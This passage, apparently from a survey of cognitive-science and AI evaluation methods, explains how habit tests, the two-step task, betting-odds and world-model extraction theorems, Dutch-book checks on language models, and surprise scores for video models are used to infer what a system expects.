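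Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that many of those participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment on 107 people with money instead of snacks, so that the devalued outcome became a financial loss. Training for three days instead of one again made no difference, and far fewer people seemed to act from habit. Those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about which outcome had lost its value. A reanalysis of the two groups' data also linked apparent habits to weak devaluation.

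Other tests for habits have been inconclusive. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who had trained for three days reduced their key pressing as much as those with less training. Forcing people to respond quickly has exposed habits in some experiments, but *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports that two such tests gave different results. It also notes that with only two possible responses, a habitual slip is hard to tell from a random error.

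Animals may also fail to recognise that an outcome has changed in value. A LessWrong post, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, compares two rat studies. In one, rats short of salt acted as if they knew that salt water would now satisfy them, although they had never drunk it in that state. In the other, thirsty rats acted as if sugar water had become more valuable only if they had drunk it while thirsty before. The rats without that experience may have expected the sugar water all along without knowing how good it would be. Evaluators should therefore check separately that each subject now values the outcome differently, for example by offering it directly.

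### The two-step task

Devaluation gives each subject only a few informative trials, while the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced, gives hundreds. On each trial the subject chooses A or B. Choice A usually leads to state a and choice B to state b (common transitions), but on 30% of trials A leads to b and B to a (rare transitions). In either state the subject makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning.

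The task tests whether the subject uses a prediction about where its first choice will lead. Researchers call a subject "model-based" if it does and "model-free" if it only repeats choices that past rewards have strengthened. The two types respond differently to rare transitions. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in b by a rare transition and gets a reward. A model-free subject becomes more likely to choose A again, while a model-based subject concludes that b is worth reaching and switches to B, which usually leads there.

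A simplified calculation shows the difference. Let both states start with a value of 0.5, and let a reward move an estimate halfway towards 1. After the trial just described, b is worth 0.75. The model-based subject calculates:

- Value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
- Value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It prefers B. The model-free subject raises its estimate for A itself to 0.75, leaves B at 0.5, and prefers A. The same reasoning gives the full pattern:

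| Last transition | Reward? | Model-free subject | Model-based subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | Repeats choice | Repeats choice |
| Common | No | Switches | Switches |
| Rare | Yes | Repeats choice | Switches |
| Rare | No | Switches | Repeats choice |

Many subjects show a mixture of these tendencies. Researchers often fit a weight w to a subject's choices, where 0 means purely model-free and 1 means purely model-based. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this hybrid model as a baseline. In the example above, a mixed subject would prefer B only if w were above about 0.71.

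Scores on the original task don't distinguish the two strategies. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both and found that the model-free agent won a reward on 55.8% of trials and the model-based agent on 55.7%. They also simulated a simpler task with a clearer difference between good and bad choices. Rare transitions fell to 20% of trials, and one state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with these probabilities swapping every 50 trials. On this task, the model-based agent won a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the model-free agent.

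#### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues' main concern was that a subject could produce the model-based pattern without predicting where its choice would lead. In the simpler task, it needs only four rules:

- After a reward in a, choose A.
- After a reward in b, choose B.
- After no reward in a, choose B.
- After no reward in b, choose A.

If the subject chose A, landed in b and got a reward, the second rule makes it switch, as a planner would. The other combinations also match the table. Simple model-free learning can acquire these rules over many trials, because where a reward appears helps predict which choice will be rewarded next. The learned rules are habits, though their triggers are unusually complex.

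These rules depend only on the last trial, while a planner's choices also reflect earlier ones, so an analysis of several past trials can expose the rules. A second strategy, which is harder to detect, uses the history of rewards to estimate which state is currently better, then chooses A or B by a fixed rule. In the simulations, it earned about as much as planning and left a very similar pattern in the choices. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had simulated 100,000 trials for each agent, and people typically do about 200. An agent using this strategy predicts where rewards are likely, but not where its own choice will take it, so the evaluator has to say which prediction they are testing for.

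The usual analysis can also mislead. On the simpler task, it made even an ordinary model-free agent appear to respond to transitions that the agent ignored. A good choice is more likely to lead to a rewarded common transition, and the agent usually valued good choices highly before the trial began, so it was inclined to repeat them anyway. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by including in the analysis whether each choice had been the better one.

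They also suggested swapping the common and rare transitions from time to time, and *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) later used this change. While the transitions are swapped, A usually leads to b, so a subject that still chooses A after a reward in a will usually end up in the wrong state. A planner that has noticed the swap will choose B. The simple rules no longer work, though a subject could still learn a larger set of rules that covers both arrangements.

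### The same tests on AI systems

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave the two-step task to a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next. They trained it by a model-free method and then froze its weights. Its choices still adapted from trial to trial and followed the model-based pattern, even though nobody had programmed the network to plan. But Akam and colleagues had warned that long training gives a subject time to learn rules that imitate planning, and artificial networks usually get far more training than people do. The pattern alone therefore does not show that the network predicted where its choices would lead. The swapping version would be a stronger test, and *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) used a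 version with signalled swaps in its simulations.

Centaur is a language model that its developers fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that any agent performing the two-step task must be able to learn from feedback, evaluate its first choice using the transitions, and remember what happened between the choice and the outcome. Requiring the agent to use the transitions is too strong if performing the task means earning rewards or producing the model-based pattern, since Akam and colleagues' simulated agents did both without using them to evaluate the first choice. Centaur could also show a planner's choices because the people it was trained to copy were planning.

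Outcome revaluation could be adapted for language-model agents. Suppose an agent learns from experience that one command produces blue reports and another produces green reports, and that both earn points. A message then announces that blue reports have become worthless. The message must not mention the commands, or the agent could follow it as an instruction. The agent then chooses between the commands without seeing any more reports. If it avoids the command that produced blue reports, it has probably connected the command, the report and the report's new value. In other runs, the evaluator would devalue green reports instead, to check that the agent does not simply dislike one command. The evaluator should also offer the agent a blue or a green report directly. If it still takes the blue one, the devaluation has failed, and its choice of command is weak evidence about habit.

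A language model may recognise a famous experiment from its training data, so evaluators should also change the story and the labels. To test for habits, they could vary how often the model is rewarded for a command during training, because a few examples in a prompt may not create a habit.

#### Agents with a world model that fail the test

Local-change adaptation tests apply the logic of revaluation to agents that move through an environment. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen and colleagues, 2020) introduced them. For example, a robot might have a fast charger to the north and a slow one to the south, and learn to go north from everywhere. Engineers then make the north charger the slower one, let the robot discover this only in a small area around that charger, and start it from elsewhere. A robot that predicts where each route leads and what it will find there should go south. One that relies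 on habit will keep going north until it has relearned each part of the route.

The original study tested MuZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible futures with a learned model. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan and colleagues, 2022) then tested two other agents with learned world models, PlaNet and DreamerV2. All three agents adapted poorly even though they make predictions by design, so failing a behavioural test does not prove that a system makes no predictions. These agents are now old, and the results provide little evidence about current ones. An agent can fail because its predictions are out of date, because the part that chooses actions does not use them properly, or because it has not registered the new value of the outcome. Cherep and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on animals, in which tests have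 sometimes failed to detect an ability because of the method used. If the control trials rule out the other causes, a failure supports the narrower conclusion that no up-to-date prediction guided this choice.

Passing a test is stronger evidence, but only against the alternative explanations that the test could expose. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a devalued food was not acting purely on past reward, but a subject that passes the ordinary two-step task may still be using Akam and colleagues' rules. Evaluators can make such rules less plausible by varying several features of the task independently. Two possible locations for the better reward and two arrangements of transitions give only four combinations, which a system could easily memorize. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024. If a system responds correctly to combinations it has never encountered, a stored list of responses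 cannot explain its success, and it becomes much more likely that the system worked out a prediction from the parts.

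## Working out expected probabilities from choices

Most of the tests described so far check whether a system expected an event. An evaluator can sometimes also work out how likely the system thought the event was by finding the point at which the system's choices change.

### Betting odds

The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, treated a degree of belief as a disposition to act and proposed measuring it by the bets a person will accept. Suppose an evaluator gives a hospital robot that collects points a ticket that is worth 100 points if the fire door is shut at six and nothing if it is open. The evaluator then offers points in exchange for the ticket. If the robot refuses 79 points and accepts 81, it values the ticket at about 80. A robot that tries to maximize its average points would do this if it gave the door an 80% chance of being shut, because 0.8 × 100 =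 80.

This calculation assumes that each extra point is worth as much to the robot as the last. Suppose the robot values points by their square root, so that 100 points are worth 10 to it and 64 points are worth 8. If it gives the door an 80% chance of being shut, the ticket is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to it, so it will sell the ticket for 64 points. An evaluator who assumed that all points were worth the same would conclude that the robot gave the door only a 64% chance of being shut.

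The calculation also assumes that the robot has no other stake in whether the door is shut. If the robot can exchange points for battery charge, it will need points more when a shut door forces it to take the longer route. The ticket then pays out just when points are most useful, so the robot will ask a higher price than the probability alone would justify.

Ramsey's solution, as *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains it, takes three steps:

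1. Find an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one whose truth makes no difference to the agent, that the agent thinks is as likely as not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the test. If the agent prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind which of the two it gets on heads and which on tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.5.
2. Use the coin to measure how much the agent values things. The square-root robot would exchange a ticket that pays 100 points on heads for a certain 25 points, so 25 points must be worth half as much to it as 100. Repeating this with a coin toss between 25 and 100 points shows that 56.25 points are worth three-quarters as much as 100.
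3. Use these values to work out other degrees of belief. Further coin tosses would put 64 points at 0.8 on the scale. The robot sells the door ticket for 64 points, so it gives the door an 80% chance of being shut.

It may be hard to find a proposition that makes no difference to an agent, but Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a version of the method that does not need one.

Ramsey also showed that an agent can avoid guaranteed losses only if its degrees of belief follow the rules of probability. If the robot gives 80 points for a ticket that returns 100 if the door is shut, and 30 points for a ticket that returns 100 if the door is open, it spends 110 points to get back 100 and loses 10 either way. Philosophers now call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

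### A theorem about competent agents

Ramsey's method requires an agent with consistent preferences, which many AI systems lack. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the agent is competent. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices alone.

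Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability that an action leads to a particular state depends only on the current state and the action, and it never changes. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. They use "world model" to mean an approximation of these transition probabilities, such as the probability that a robot meets somebody if it drives on at a blind corner.

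The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a chain of these simple goals, and its depth n is the number of them in the chain. An either-or goal consists of several chains, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

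The agent is "goal-conditioned", which means that it chooses each action based on a goal and the history so far. The theorem assumes that it always chooses the same action when given the same goal and history. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of success on every goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For example, if the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

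Let p be a true transition probability and p̂ the estimate that an observer extracts from the agent's choices. For any depth n greater than 1, the theorem gives this limit on the error:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45) ≈ 0.105 when n = 51, and at most √(0.5/450) ≈ 0.033 when n = 501. Even a poor agent's choices are informative if it can pursue long goals. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but the error for p = 0.5 is still at most 0.1 when n = 501.

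The limit is less informative about rare events. If p is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 501, the error can be as large as 0.002, which is twice the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned that a rare accident is possible.

### How the extraction works

The proof gives an algorithm for finding each probability. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what probability a robot assigns to meeting somebody if it drives on at the corner. In each trial, the robot goes to the corner, drives on, and either meets somebody or does not.

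1. Choose a number of trials, N, and a threshold, k.
2. Give the robot an either-or goal. It can drive on as its very first action and then meet somebody in at most k of the N trials, or it can wait as its first action and then meet somebody in more than k of them.
3. Record the first action, which shows which half of the goal the robot has chosen to pursue.
4. Raise k one step at a time and find k*, the lowest threshold at which the robot drives on first.
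5. Estimate the probability as k*/N.

The robot must commit itself at the first action, because no series of trials can satisfy both halves. It has unlimited time and can always get back to the corner, so a perfect robot's chance of success depends only on how often it will meet somebody. If the true probability is 0.3 and there are ten trials, the chances are:

| Threshold k | Meets somebody at most k times | Meets somebody more than k times | Better first action |
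|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Wait |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Wait |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Wait |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Drive on |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Drive on |

A perfect robot switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 3/10. The paper's pseudocode subtracts half a trial from k* before dividing, which makes little difference when N is large.

A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it may choose the worse half of the goal whenever that half is at least 50% as likely to succeed as the better one. This holds at thresholds of 2 and 3 but not at 1 or 4. The robot could therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

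A goal with N trials has a depth of 2N + 1, because each trial has two links (driving on at the corner, and what happens next) and the first action adds one more. A depth of 51 therefore means 25 trials, and 501 means 250. The estimate can be much more accurate than the theorem guarantees. With 25 trials, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.105, but the robot has to switch at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, an error of 0.02.

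The evaluator needs to see only the first action for each goal and never has to run the trials. They can find the threshold where the first action switches by starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the range, which takes about five questions for 25 trials. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

The procedure also avoids Ramsey's problem of measuring what prizes are worth. Both halves of the goal lead to the same result, success, so the robot should pick the more likely half. The evaluator must still know that the robot is pursuing the goal it was given, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same choices.

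### Agents that fail at some goals

Real agents may do well at most goals and fail completely at a few. For such an agent, δ is 1 and the theorem places no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues tested whether extraction would still work. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of random movement through it, between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. At every length, the agents failed completely at some goals.

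The researchers used a simpler algorithm that has the agent choose between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. Suppose the agent gives an event a probability of 0.3. It will bet on the event happening twice in a row (9%) rather than on it failing to happen ten times in a row (2.8%), but it will prefer the ten failures to three successes in a row (2.7%). The agent's preference switches between two and three successes, so the algorithm uses the midpoint, 2.5, and solves p^2.5 = (1 − p)^10, which gives a probability of about 0.28.

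The table gives the average error in the probabilities that the researchers recovered.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped much more when the agents had plenty of experience, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own expectations. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 cases typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the table. So the algorithm seems to have recovered the agents' expectations, including their mistakes.

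However, these agents used explicit world models to plan. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from choices alone. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that agents built without a world model must acquire one.

### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The choices of agents that look only one step ahead, however, do not reveal transition probabilities. In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that even when an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices place no limits on the transition probabilities.

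Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants. If the robot is equally likely to meet somebody at a corner whether it waits or drives on, both actions are equally good. This is true whether the probability is 1% or 99%, so a perfect agent could choose either action, and we could not infer the probability from its choice. The either-or goals avoid this problem by tying each first action to a different later outcome. The agent then has to judge whether the event is likely enough to bet on, which it cannot do by comparing actions alone.

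### Random choices and hidden states

Two assumptions in the theorem exclude many real systems. Language models' choices are partly random, and robots rarely see everything around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent chooses at random, the evaluator looks for the threshold at which one first action becomes more probable than the other. This works only if the failure rate δ is below 0.5, because an agent with a rate of exactly 0.5 could toss a coin for every either-or goal and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 with 25 trials and 0.046 with 250 by Cifuentes's formula, compared with 0.105 and 0.033 for an agent that does not choose at random. An evaluator who sees only the agent's actions would also have to give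 it each goal many times to learn which action it favours.

The same guarantee holds if the agent cannot see the true state, even if every state looks identical to it. This is less impressive than it sounds because the goals have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random and will eventually pass the corner as often as it needs to. Only its first decision matters, and for that it has to know the probability. Cifuentes points out that an agent could achieve such a goal without realising it, and that the result might fail if the agent had to act quickly. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the true state, a perfect agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

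Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The goals in Richens and colleagues' main algorithm combine a huge number of possible sequences, since 12 successes in 25 trials can be arranged in about 5.2 million ways. Cifuentes's goals offer only two sequences each, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer, in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

### Recovering a model from learned values

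Many agents learn how good each action is without learning an explicit model of what it leads to. For each state, action and goal, they store an action value, which is an estimate of total future reward, with later rewards given less weight. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover a world model from these values. Their method is white-box, but it uses the same reasoning as the betting examples.

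In the Bellman equation, the value of an action is the average value of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose driving on leads either to a ward, worth 10 for the current goal, or to a lift, worth 2. If the agent values driving on at 7.6, it implicitly gives the ward a probability of 0.7, because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

With three possible destinations, one goal is not enough. If the third is a storeroom worth 6, the value of 7.6 fits probabilities of 0.7 for the ward, 0.3 for the lift and 0 for the storeroom, but it also fits 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. A second goal can distinguish between these. If the storeroom is worth 10 for that goal and the other destinations are worth 0, driving on has a value of 0 under the first set of probabilities and 4 under the second. Letcher and colleagues prove that if an action has N known possible outcomes, N − 1 goals are enough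 for almost any choice of rewards. Their method, called P-learning, starts with a guess at the model and adjusts it to fit the agent's values as closely as possible.

Researchers tested P-learning on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents learned to move the fingertip to four positions without being given an explicit model of how the arm moves. Their action values were rather inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57 (0 would be perfect), but the model that P-learning extracted from those values had an error of only 0.00012. Presumably, the values of neighbouring states, though inaccurate overall, were consistent enough with each other for P-learning to work out how the arm moves.

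To check the model, the researchers trained new policies entirely inside it and tested them on the real simulation. These policies were close to the best possible on three goals the original agents had never encountered: a more distant position, a specific pair of joint angles and a specific speed. When the researchers varied the size of the agents' neural networks, the agents that performed better had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

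In a second task, MountainCar, one agent learned to drive a car to four positions on a hill, and another learned to reach four speeds. The models the researchers extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The agents may have made the same mistakes, or P-learning may have added the same error to both models.

These results fill part of the gap left by Richens and colleagues' experiment, because these agents had no explicit world model. But both tasks are small and involve no chance events. Letcher and colleagues also tested the method successfully in a simple four-room maze with chance events, but they have not tried it on very large environments, and it applies only to agents that learn action values.

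### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves a world model exists in an agent's policy, meaning its whole pattern of choices. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything about its environment in a deeper sense. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes a similar point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, in which an agent must adapt to changes in its environment. In his example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. The observer varies how common the condition is and notes when the agent switches treatments. Suppose treatment A cures half of all patients, and treatment B helps only those with the condition. If the agent switches to B once 62.5% of patients have the condition, it acts as if B cures 80% of patients with the condition, since 0.8 ×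 62.5% = 50%. Levine says that this theorem does not show whether or how the agent represents such an estimate.

A robot could pass the corner test by following a simple rule. An engineer who had measured how often people come round the corner could program it to wait first if k is below 3 and otherwise drive on. The algorithm would return a probability of 0.3, although nothing in the robot would represent a person coming round the corner. Like the earlier rule-following robot, it would only store instructions based on somebody else's prediction.

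The proof needs only a small set of goals for each probability, and a stored list could easily cover those. An evaluator who wants evidence of a real model should therefore also test other kinds of goals that depend on the same probability. As in the tests for habits, a stored list becomes less plausible as it has to cover more cases, and Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth.

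Even if the agent has a model, it may not have used the model on a particular occasion. A robot that knows how often people come round the corner may still slow down there out of habit. In Chalmers's terms, the algorithm can provide evidence that the robot has a standing attitude, but not that the attitude was active when the robot slowed down.

The theorem shows how to recover the true probabilities, but an evaluator usually wants to know what the system expected, even if it was wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm can recover the agent's own expectations if its choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. They acknowledge that this assumes the agent has a model. An evaluator who makes this assumption can use the algorithm to find out what the agent expects, but cannot cite the result as evidence that the agent has expectations.

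Older theorems about rational choice have the same limitation. Richens and colleagues note that Leonard Savage's theorem might assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts completely at random. Ramsey himself moved towards a less psychological view in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript that treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this view, a probability of 0.8 could be part of the best theory of someone's choices without matching anything in their mind.

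Richens and colleagues conclude that the information needed to reconstruct the world model must be somewhere in a neural network agent's activations, because its choices depend on them. Finding that information there requires other methods.

### Stated probabilities and bets in language models

Language models can state probabilities directly, so evaluators can compare what a model says with how it bets. They can first check whether its stated probabilities are consistent with each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applied Ramsey's test to forecasts about shares. On each of 100 stock-days (one share on one day), the researchers asked the model GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions and looked for a set of bets that would make money from its answers whatever happened. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the total amount staked. The profit was at least 0.1% on 48 stock-days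 and at least 1% on six. Rounding could account for only 0.005%, so the inconsistency was real but usually small. The degree of inconsistency varied across the 15 models in the study. Since these were all stated forecasts, the test does not show whether a model would act on any of them.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a way to compare statements with decisions. The researchers first give the model the evidence and ask for the probability of an event, without mentioning any actions or payoffs. They do this five times, separately from the decisions, and average the answers. They then present the same case as a decision, in several versions that all have the same break-even probability. For a break-even probability of 25%, the amounts are:

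| Version | The model gives up | If the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | A premium of 100 | It receives 400 |
| Bet | A stake of 100 | It wins 300 and gets its stake back |
| Prevention | A cost of 100 | It avoids a loss of 400 |
| Reward | A certain gain of 100 | It receives 400 |

Two further versions would replace the amounts with a statement that missing the event is three times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the same break-even point.

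A model that states a probability of 40% should accept all of these offers. If it declines them all, it may be acting on a lower probability than it states, or it may dislike risk. If it buys the insurance but refuses the bet, the reason is probably the wording rather than a different expectation, since the evidence and the break-even point are the same. An evaluator could also change the break-even probability and see where the model switches from accepting to declining. A model that accepts at 30% but declines at 35% is acting as if the probability were somewhere between the two, whatever it states.

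*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* inferred such switching points from models' choices. In weaker models, these points changed systematically with the wording of decisions that were supposed to be equivalent. The strongest models largely did not show this effect. The study concludes that even the weaker models have degrees of belief that explain how their actions vary, but may not hold them as probabilities. If a weaker model gives one event a probability of 70% and another 50%, an evaluator can reasonably infer that it expects the first more strongly, but should not assume that it will accept a bet on the first event that breaks even at 65%.

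*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether a language model acts on information it does not state, as in the earlier umbrella example. The method trains two statistical models to predict what actually happened. One uses only the probability that the language model stated, and the other also uses the action it took. If the second predicts better, the action reflects information that the stated probability left out. The comparison needs many cases, so it cannot show which action depended on an unstated prediction.

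## Surprise as evidence of an earlier expectation

The tests so far examine what a system does before an event. An evaluator can also let the event happen, or make something else happen instead, and look for surprise, meaning a measured mismatch between what the system expected and what it then observed. The term doesn't imply any feeling. If a hospital robot finds the fire door open just after six and stops to scan it again, it may have expected the door to be shut.

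### Infants and hidden objects

Psychologists developed this method, which they call violation of expectation, to study infants, who cannot say what they expect. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used it in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*. Their experiment had three steps:

1. The infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest and looked at it less. Psychologists call this habituation.
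2. The experimenters placed a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it.
3. The infants saw two events. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event. The researchers concluded that the infants knew the box was still there, expected the screen to stop against it, and were surprised or puzzled when it did not.

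Infants also look longer at things that are new to them, so they may have been responding to novelty rather than impossibility. Habituation helps to answer this objection because the infants had already grown used to the full swing. If only novelty interested them, they should have looked longer at the shorter swing in the possible event. In a control experiment, the researchers put the box beside the screen, where it could not block either swing, and the infants did not look longer at the full swing.

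Infants may look longer at something for reasons other than surprise. They may prefer it to something new if they have not completely lost interest in it, and Rivera, Wakeley and Langer argued in 1999 that infants may just like to watch a screen that moves further. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) note in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that habituation reduces such alternative explanations only to some degree.

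### Surprise scores for video models

Garrido and colleagues applied the method to AI models that predict video. These models' predictions are available as numbers, so an evaluator doesn't need to time how long a model looks at something.

The model receives a few frames as context and predicts the frames that follow. Some models predict the pixels. Others, such as Meta's V-JEPA, predict an encoding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the frames. V-JEPA's encoder f encodes the context, its predictor p predicts the encoding of the next frames, and a second encoder g encodes the frames that actually arrive. Surprise at time t is the distance between the last two:

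S(t) = ‖ p(f(context frames)) − g(actual next frames) ‖₁

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The evaluator repeats this calculation along the clip and takes either the average or the maximum as the clip's score. The model passes a pair if the impossible clip gets the higher score.

Suppose that a ball rolls behind a wall. In the possible clip it comes out on the other side, and in the impossible clip it never reappears. The clips are identical until then, so the model makes the same prediction for both. If an encoding had only three numbers, the prediction might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.5). The actual frames might be encoded as (0.7, 0.2, 0.5) with the ball and (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) without it. Surprise is then:

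- Possible clip: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2
- Impossible clip: 0.7 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8

The scores for the whole clips might look like this:

| Clip | Ball enters | Ball hidden | Ball due to reappear | Just after | End | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| Impossible | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.8 |

The model passes this pair on either measure. Surprise also has a small peak at the start of both clips, because a model can rarely predict that an object is about to enter the frame.

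This method combines the two approaches that Bieger and colleagues proposed. The evaluator builds a situation in which different predictions would lead to different results, then reads the result from the model's internals. Garrido and colleagues could not do this with models that produce only text, so they showed those models both videos in a pair and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Like any answer given on request, these replies are weaker evidence of an earlier expectation than a result read from the model's internals.

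### V-JEPA's results

V-JEPA learned from ordinary videos by predicting the encodings of masked parts. Garrido and colleagues tested it on pairs of clips from three benchmarks without training it for the task. It picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs from IntPhys (simple simulated scenes), 66% from GRASP (also simulated), and 62% from InfLevel-lab (films of real objects).

Random guessing would give 50%, but some benchmarks contain accidental clues. Twenty untrained networks averaged 58% on the GRASP clips about whether objects need support. Only V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks on all three benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than untrained networks. The researchers chose the amount of context that gave each model its best result on each physical property, so these are the highest scores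 possible under this method.

A smaller version of V-JEPA did well when an object vanished, jumped to another place or changed shape. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks when one object passed through another or failed to move after a collision.

Single clips are harder to judge than pairs. A busy scene in which nothing impossible happens may produce a surprise of 0.5 throughout. Its average is then higher than that of the impossible clip in the example, but its maximum is still below 0.8. The table shows how often the largest V-JEPA model was wrong on the IntPhys test set. For single clips, an error means that a randomly chosen possible clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen impossible one.

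| Property | Pairs, average | Pairs, maximum | Single clips, average | Single clips, maximum | People, single clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 19.2% | 24% |
| Shape constancy | 0.0% | 4.4% | 39.2% | 21.9% | 26% |
| Continuity | 0.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 29.7% | 38% |

Average surprise works almost perfectly when the evaluator has a matched clip for comparison. Without one, maximum surprise works better, and on that measure V-JEPA made slightly fewer errors than people. An evaluator monitoring a robot at work will rarely have a matched clip, so the single-clip results better indicate how well the method would work there.

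### Harder scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, longer periods in which objects are hidden, and cameras that sometimes look away and back. Each scene has four videos. In one example, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way, and either changes direction or rolls straight on. Changing direction is possible only with the brick, and rolling straight on is possible only without it. A model that is always more surprised by a change of direction will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, so it scores only 50%.

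| Model | What it produces | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predicted encoding | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicted encoding | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | Predicted video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Predicted pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text answer | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | Plausibility rating | Not given | 96.4% |

Even these low scores are somewhat inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, obtained 52% for V-JEPA 2 on the same benchmark. They also trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by young children, and it scored 50%. When they plotted surprise over time for two pairs of clips, the curves for the possible and impossible clips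 were almost the same, yet all the V-JEPA models they tested passed one pair and failed the other. They concluded that accuracy based on average surprise is very sensitive to noise.

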